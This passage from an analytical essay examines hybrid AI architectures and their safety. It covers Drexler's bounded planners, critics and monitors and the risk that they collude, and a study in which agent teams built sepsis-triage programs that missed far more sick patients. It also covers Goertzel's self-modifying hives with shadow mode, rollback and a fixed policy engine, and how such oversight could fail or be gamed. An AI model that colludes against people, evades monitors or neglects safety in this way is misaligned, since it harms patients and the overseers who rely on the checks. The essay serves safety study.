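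The proposal also assumes that a system with a bounded task has no reason to seek power, because finishing on time and within budget doesn't require unlimited resources. It further assumes that the components won't work together against people. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's more recent summary of these ideas, argues that competing planners, critics and monitors with different training and limited communication would make collusion difficult. People could then trust the system because of its structure, even if no single component were fully reliable.

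A hybrid design would keep a much more capable AI under control only if its components tend to fail independently. Critics built on the same model, or trained on much the same text, may miss the same fault, as ARc's three translators apparently did. Companies would have to pay for models that really differ, and only a few developers make the strongest ones.

A plan for a factory may also be so complicated that the people choosing it can't judge it without AI advice. If they nearly always accept the planner's recommendation, the planner makes the decision in practice. It might then pose most of the same problems as a single powerful agent, even though it never uses a tool.

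Drexler accepts that faulty objectives, deception and human misuse remain risks, and treats them as problems for engineering and governance. He also accepts that somebody may build dangerous autonomous agents anyway. Preventing these agents from doing catastrophic harm might require cooperation between people that is hard to achieve.

### How teams of agents neglect safety

In November 2026, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues) tested whether a team of agents acts as safely as one agent running the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all cooperative. Each team or single agent had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

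Each team received two goals that it couldn't achieve together. The program had to detect at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatments, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which one to give up.

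Programs built by teams tended to detect a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. It was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's ability nor its result on another task predicted how safely a team of its copies would behave.

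Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Each programmer in a team had only one module to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. Across all the models, the single agents' advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

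Some obvious remedies didn't reliably help, including a group chat, mutual code review, safety-focused reviews, and an instruction that made every programmer responsible for the safety of the whole. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. In the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which still had an 8-point gap.

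Results for Opus 4.1 were similar on a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals. An ethics lead outside the normal chain of command was enough to raise the team's score above a single consultant's, although another language model did the scoring.

All the models in the study came from Anthropic, and Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks in which safety and business goals conflict. A single agent is also an imperfect standard of safety. Still, the experiments are direct evidence against assuming that a system made of well-behaved parts will behave well. They partly support Drexler, because changing the team's structure had a large effect even though the model stayed the same. But adding critics, which his design relies on, did little by itself. The remedy that worked gave one agent authority over the whole team's work, whereas Drexler wants to keep each system's authority narrow.

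### When a stronger model makes readable parts unnecessary

The readable part of a hybrid system gives people control only as long as it does something important. Language models have already taken over some of the work of symbolic engines, both in Hyperon's move to OmegaClaw and in AI systems that prove theorems. If a company can get better results by giving the model more of the work, competitors that don't do the same may fall behind.

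Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected competition to have the opposite effect. They thought that language agents would be more capable than other kinds, and that governments, companies and consumers would prefer systems they could understand. A commenter on the online version of their argument was less sure that such agents could compete. The commenter recalled that Paul Christiano, who had worked on a similar design, had worried about attacks on the underlying model and had proposed costly defences.

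Goertzel's team is trying to reverse the trend in its own agents. In August 2026, Goertzel wrote in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that the developers were moving control step by step from the language model to the Atomspace, where the agent's values would be stored explicitly. He gives no measurements of their progress.

Stronger models are more likely to replace some readable parts than others. A better model can take over the work of a planner or a sentence interpreter. A program that decides whether an agent may make a payment limits what the agent can do, and improving the model gives no reason to hand it that decision. CaMeL shows that enforcement can be slow and restrictive, so companies may still be tempted to remove it. But a simple permission check adds little overhead and can stay in place however much the model improves.

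### A system that changes itself

A proof or an audit applies to a particular version of a system. If the system rewrites itself, the result may not apply to the new version. This matters especially for Hyperon, whose MeTTa programs can rewrite themselves.

Goertzel's August plan makes self-modification a routine. The "RSI" in its title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, and "ASI" for artificial superintelligence. A group of OmegaClaw agents, which he calls a hive, would repeat the following steps:

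1. The hive takes a set of tests that covers many abilities, including learning, cooperation and how well people can govern it.
2. The agents choose one new mechanism, such as a method of reasoning from a research paper, and program it.
3. The new mechanism runs in "shadow mode" beside the part that it might replace. The hive records what it would do but gives it no authority.
4. The agents compare the old and new versions under the same conditions and adjust the mechanism.
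5. The hive adopts the mechanism, sets it aside or rejects it, and then starts again with another one.

The plan has several safeguards. Some tests stay hidden until the code is final so the agents can't prepare for them. The hive keeps a record of versions and can return to an earlier one. People choose the direction of the research and can keep a risky change in shadow mode. In SelfLab, one of ten planned test environments, a fixed program called a policy engine, which Goertzel describes as boring and deterministic, controls what the agents may do. Learned components can help with reviews but "can never talk their way into new permissions".

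The fixed policy engine is the strongest of these safeguards. To protect a working hive as well as it protects a test environment, the engine would have to cover every action with consequences, and the agents would have to be unable to change its code, its rules or the data it uses. Its rules, like other written rules, would block only what their authors thought of.

Shadow mode is good at showing whether a mechanism makes poor choices, but it can't show what those choices would have led to, because the hive never acts on them. It may also miss the effects of combining mechanisms. Goertzel proposes to test three mechanisms in all eight combinations, from none to all three, but 20 mechanisms would have more than a million combinations.

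He expects some combinations to matter a great deal. He thinks ten patiently added components might suddenly "click together" and produce abilities that no smaller set has. He welcomes this as progress towards AGI, but for anyone trying to keep control, it means a hive could pass every test of its separate parts and then change abruptly after one more addition.

Rollback restores the program, but it can't withdraw a message, return money or delete copies that other people made. Goertzel also wants to connect a hundred or more hives so that they can exchange code and advice. The network could run without a central controller, and each hive's owners would choose its values. If one hive found a dangerous fault in its code and returned to an earlier version, the others might keep using the faulty code.

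Much of the testing system doesn't exist yet, although the team is already trying out preliminary versions of the loop. Goertzel wants the agents to build the test environments under human guidance. The developers would then check the tests by seeing whether deliberately bad agents score badly on them. This is a sensible precaution, but the tests may still have the same blind spots as the agents that wrote them. Goertzel says the plan could also fail because the evaluations are too expensive or too easy to game, the mechanisms don't work well together, or people have to intervene constantly.

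Drexler would avoid much of this problem by keeping learning separate from use. Developers can freeze a trained model so it doesn't change while it performs its task, which gives people a fixed version to test, and train its successor separately. This doesn't slow AI development, and Drexler expects AI systems to speed up every stage of it. But the improvement would come from a process with many participants instead of one system that rewrites its own code.

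### Do safer architectures speed up dangerous capabilities?

Many of the parts that might make an AI easier to control also make it more capable. Schema's readable programs, for example, improved its agents' scores. Herd expects memory, planning and self-monitoring to strengthen one another. Building these parts takes much less computing power than training a model, so individuals and small companies can contribute. Herd therefore lists two drawbacks of his own proposal, that AGI would arrive sooner and that careless or malicious people would have powerful open-source agents.

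Herd replies that the benefit may outweigh the harm. He and others had kept quiet about these ideas because they seemed risky to spread, but programmers were already building such agents, and safety researchers were losing time by not discussing them. In a later comment, Herd writes that he increasingly suspects people should build humanlike agents of this kind, since he sees no way to persuade the whole world to pause and expects other routes to AGI to be harder to control. But he had not started helping to build them, because too few people had examined his ideas critically for him to rule out wishful thinking.

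Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if people are going to invest in agents, the money should go to language agents instead of agents trained by reward alone. They don't recommend making agents more capable, and say that it may be safer not to build agents at all. Their advice about investment is sound only if the money would otherwise have gone to something more dangerous. But they also predict that the safety benefits of language agents will attract investment, and some of that might be new money that speeds up the whole field.

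The philosopher Yum has argued that making AI easier to align may do more harm than good, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a malicious user. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns, but replies that the original argument was about people losing control of AI, not about people using it to cause harm. The risk of losing control could therefore fall while the risk of misuse rises.

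The trade-off differs for each part of a hybrid system. Long-term memory, a planner or a simulator extends what an agent can do, so it needs a strong safety case to justify the extra capability. A policy engine that only refuses actions adds little capability by itself, although it may encourage companies to use agents for riskier work. A proof checker is in between. It rejects false proofs, but developers can also use the accepted ones to train a stronger model, as they did with AlphaProof.
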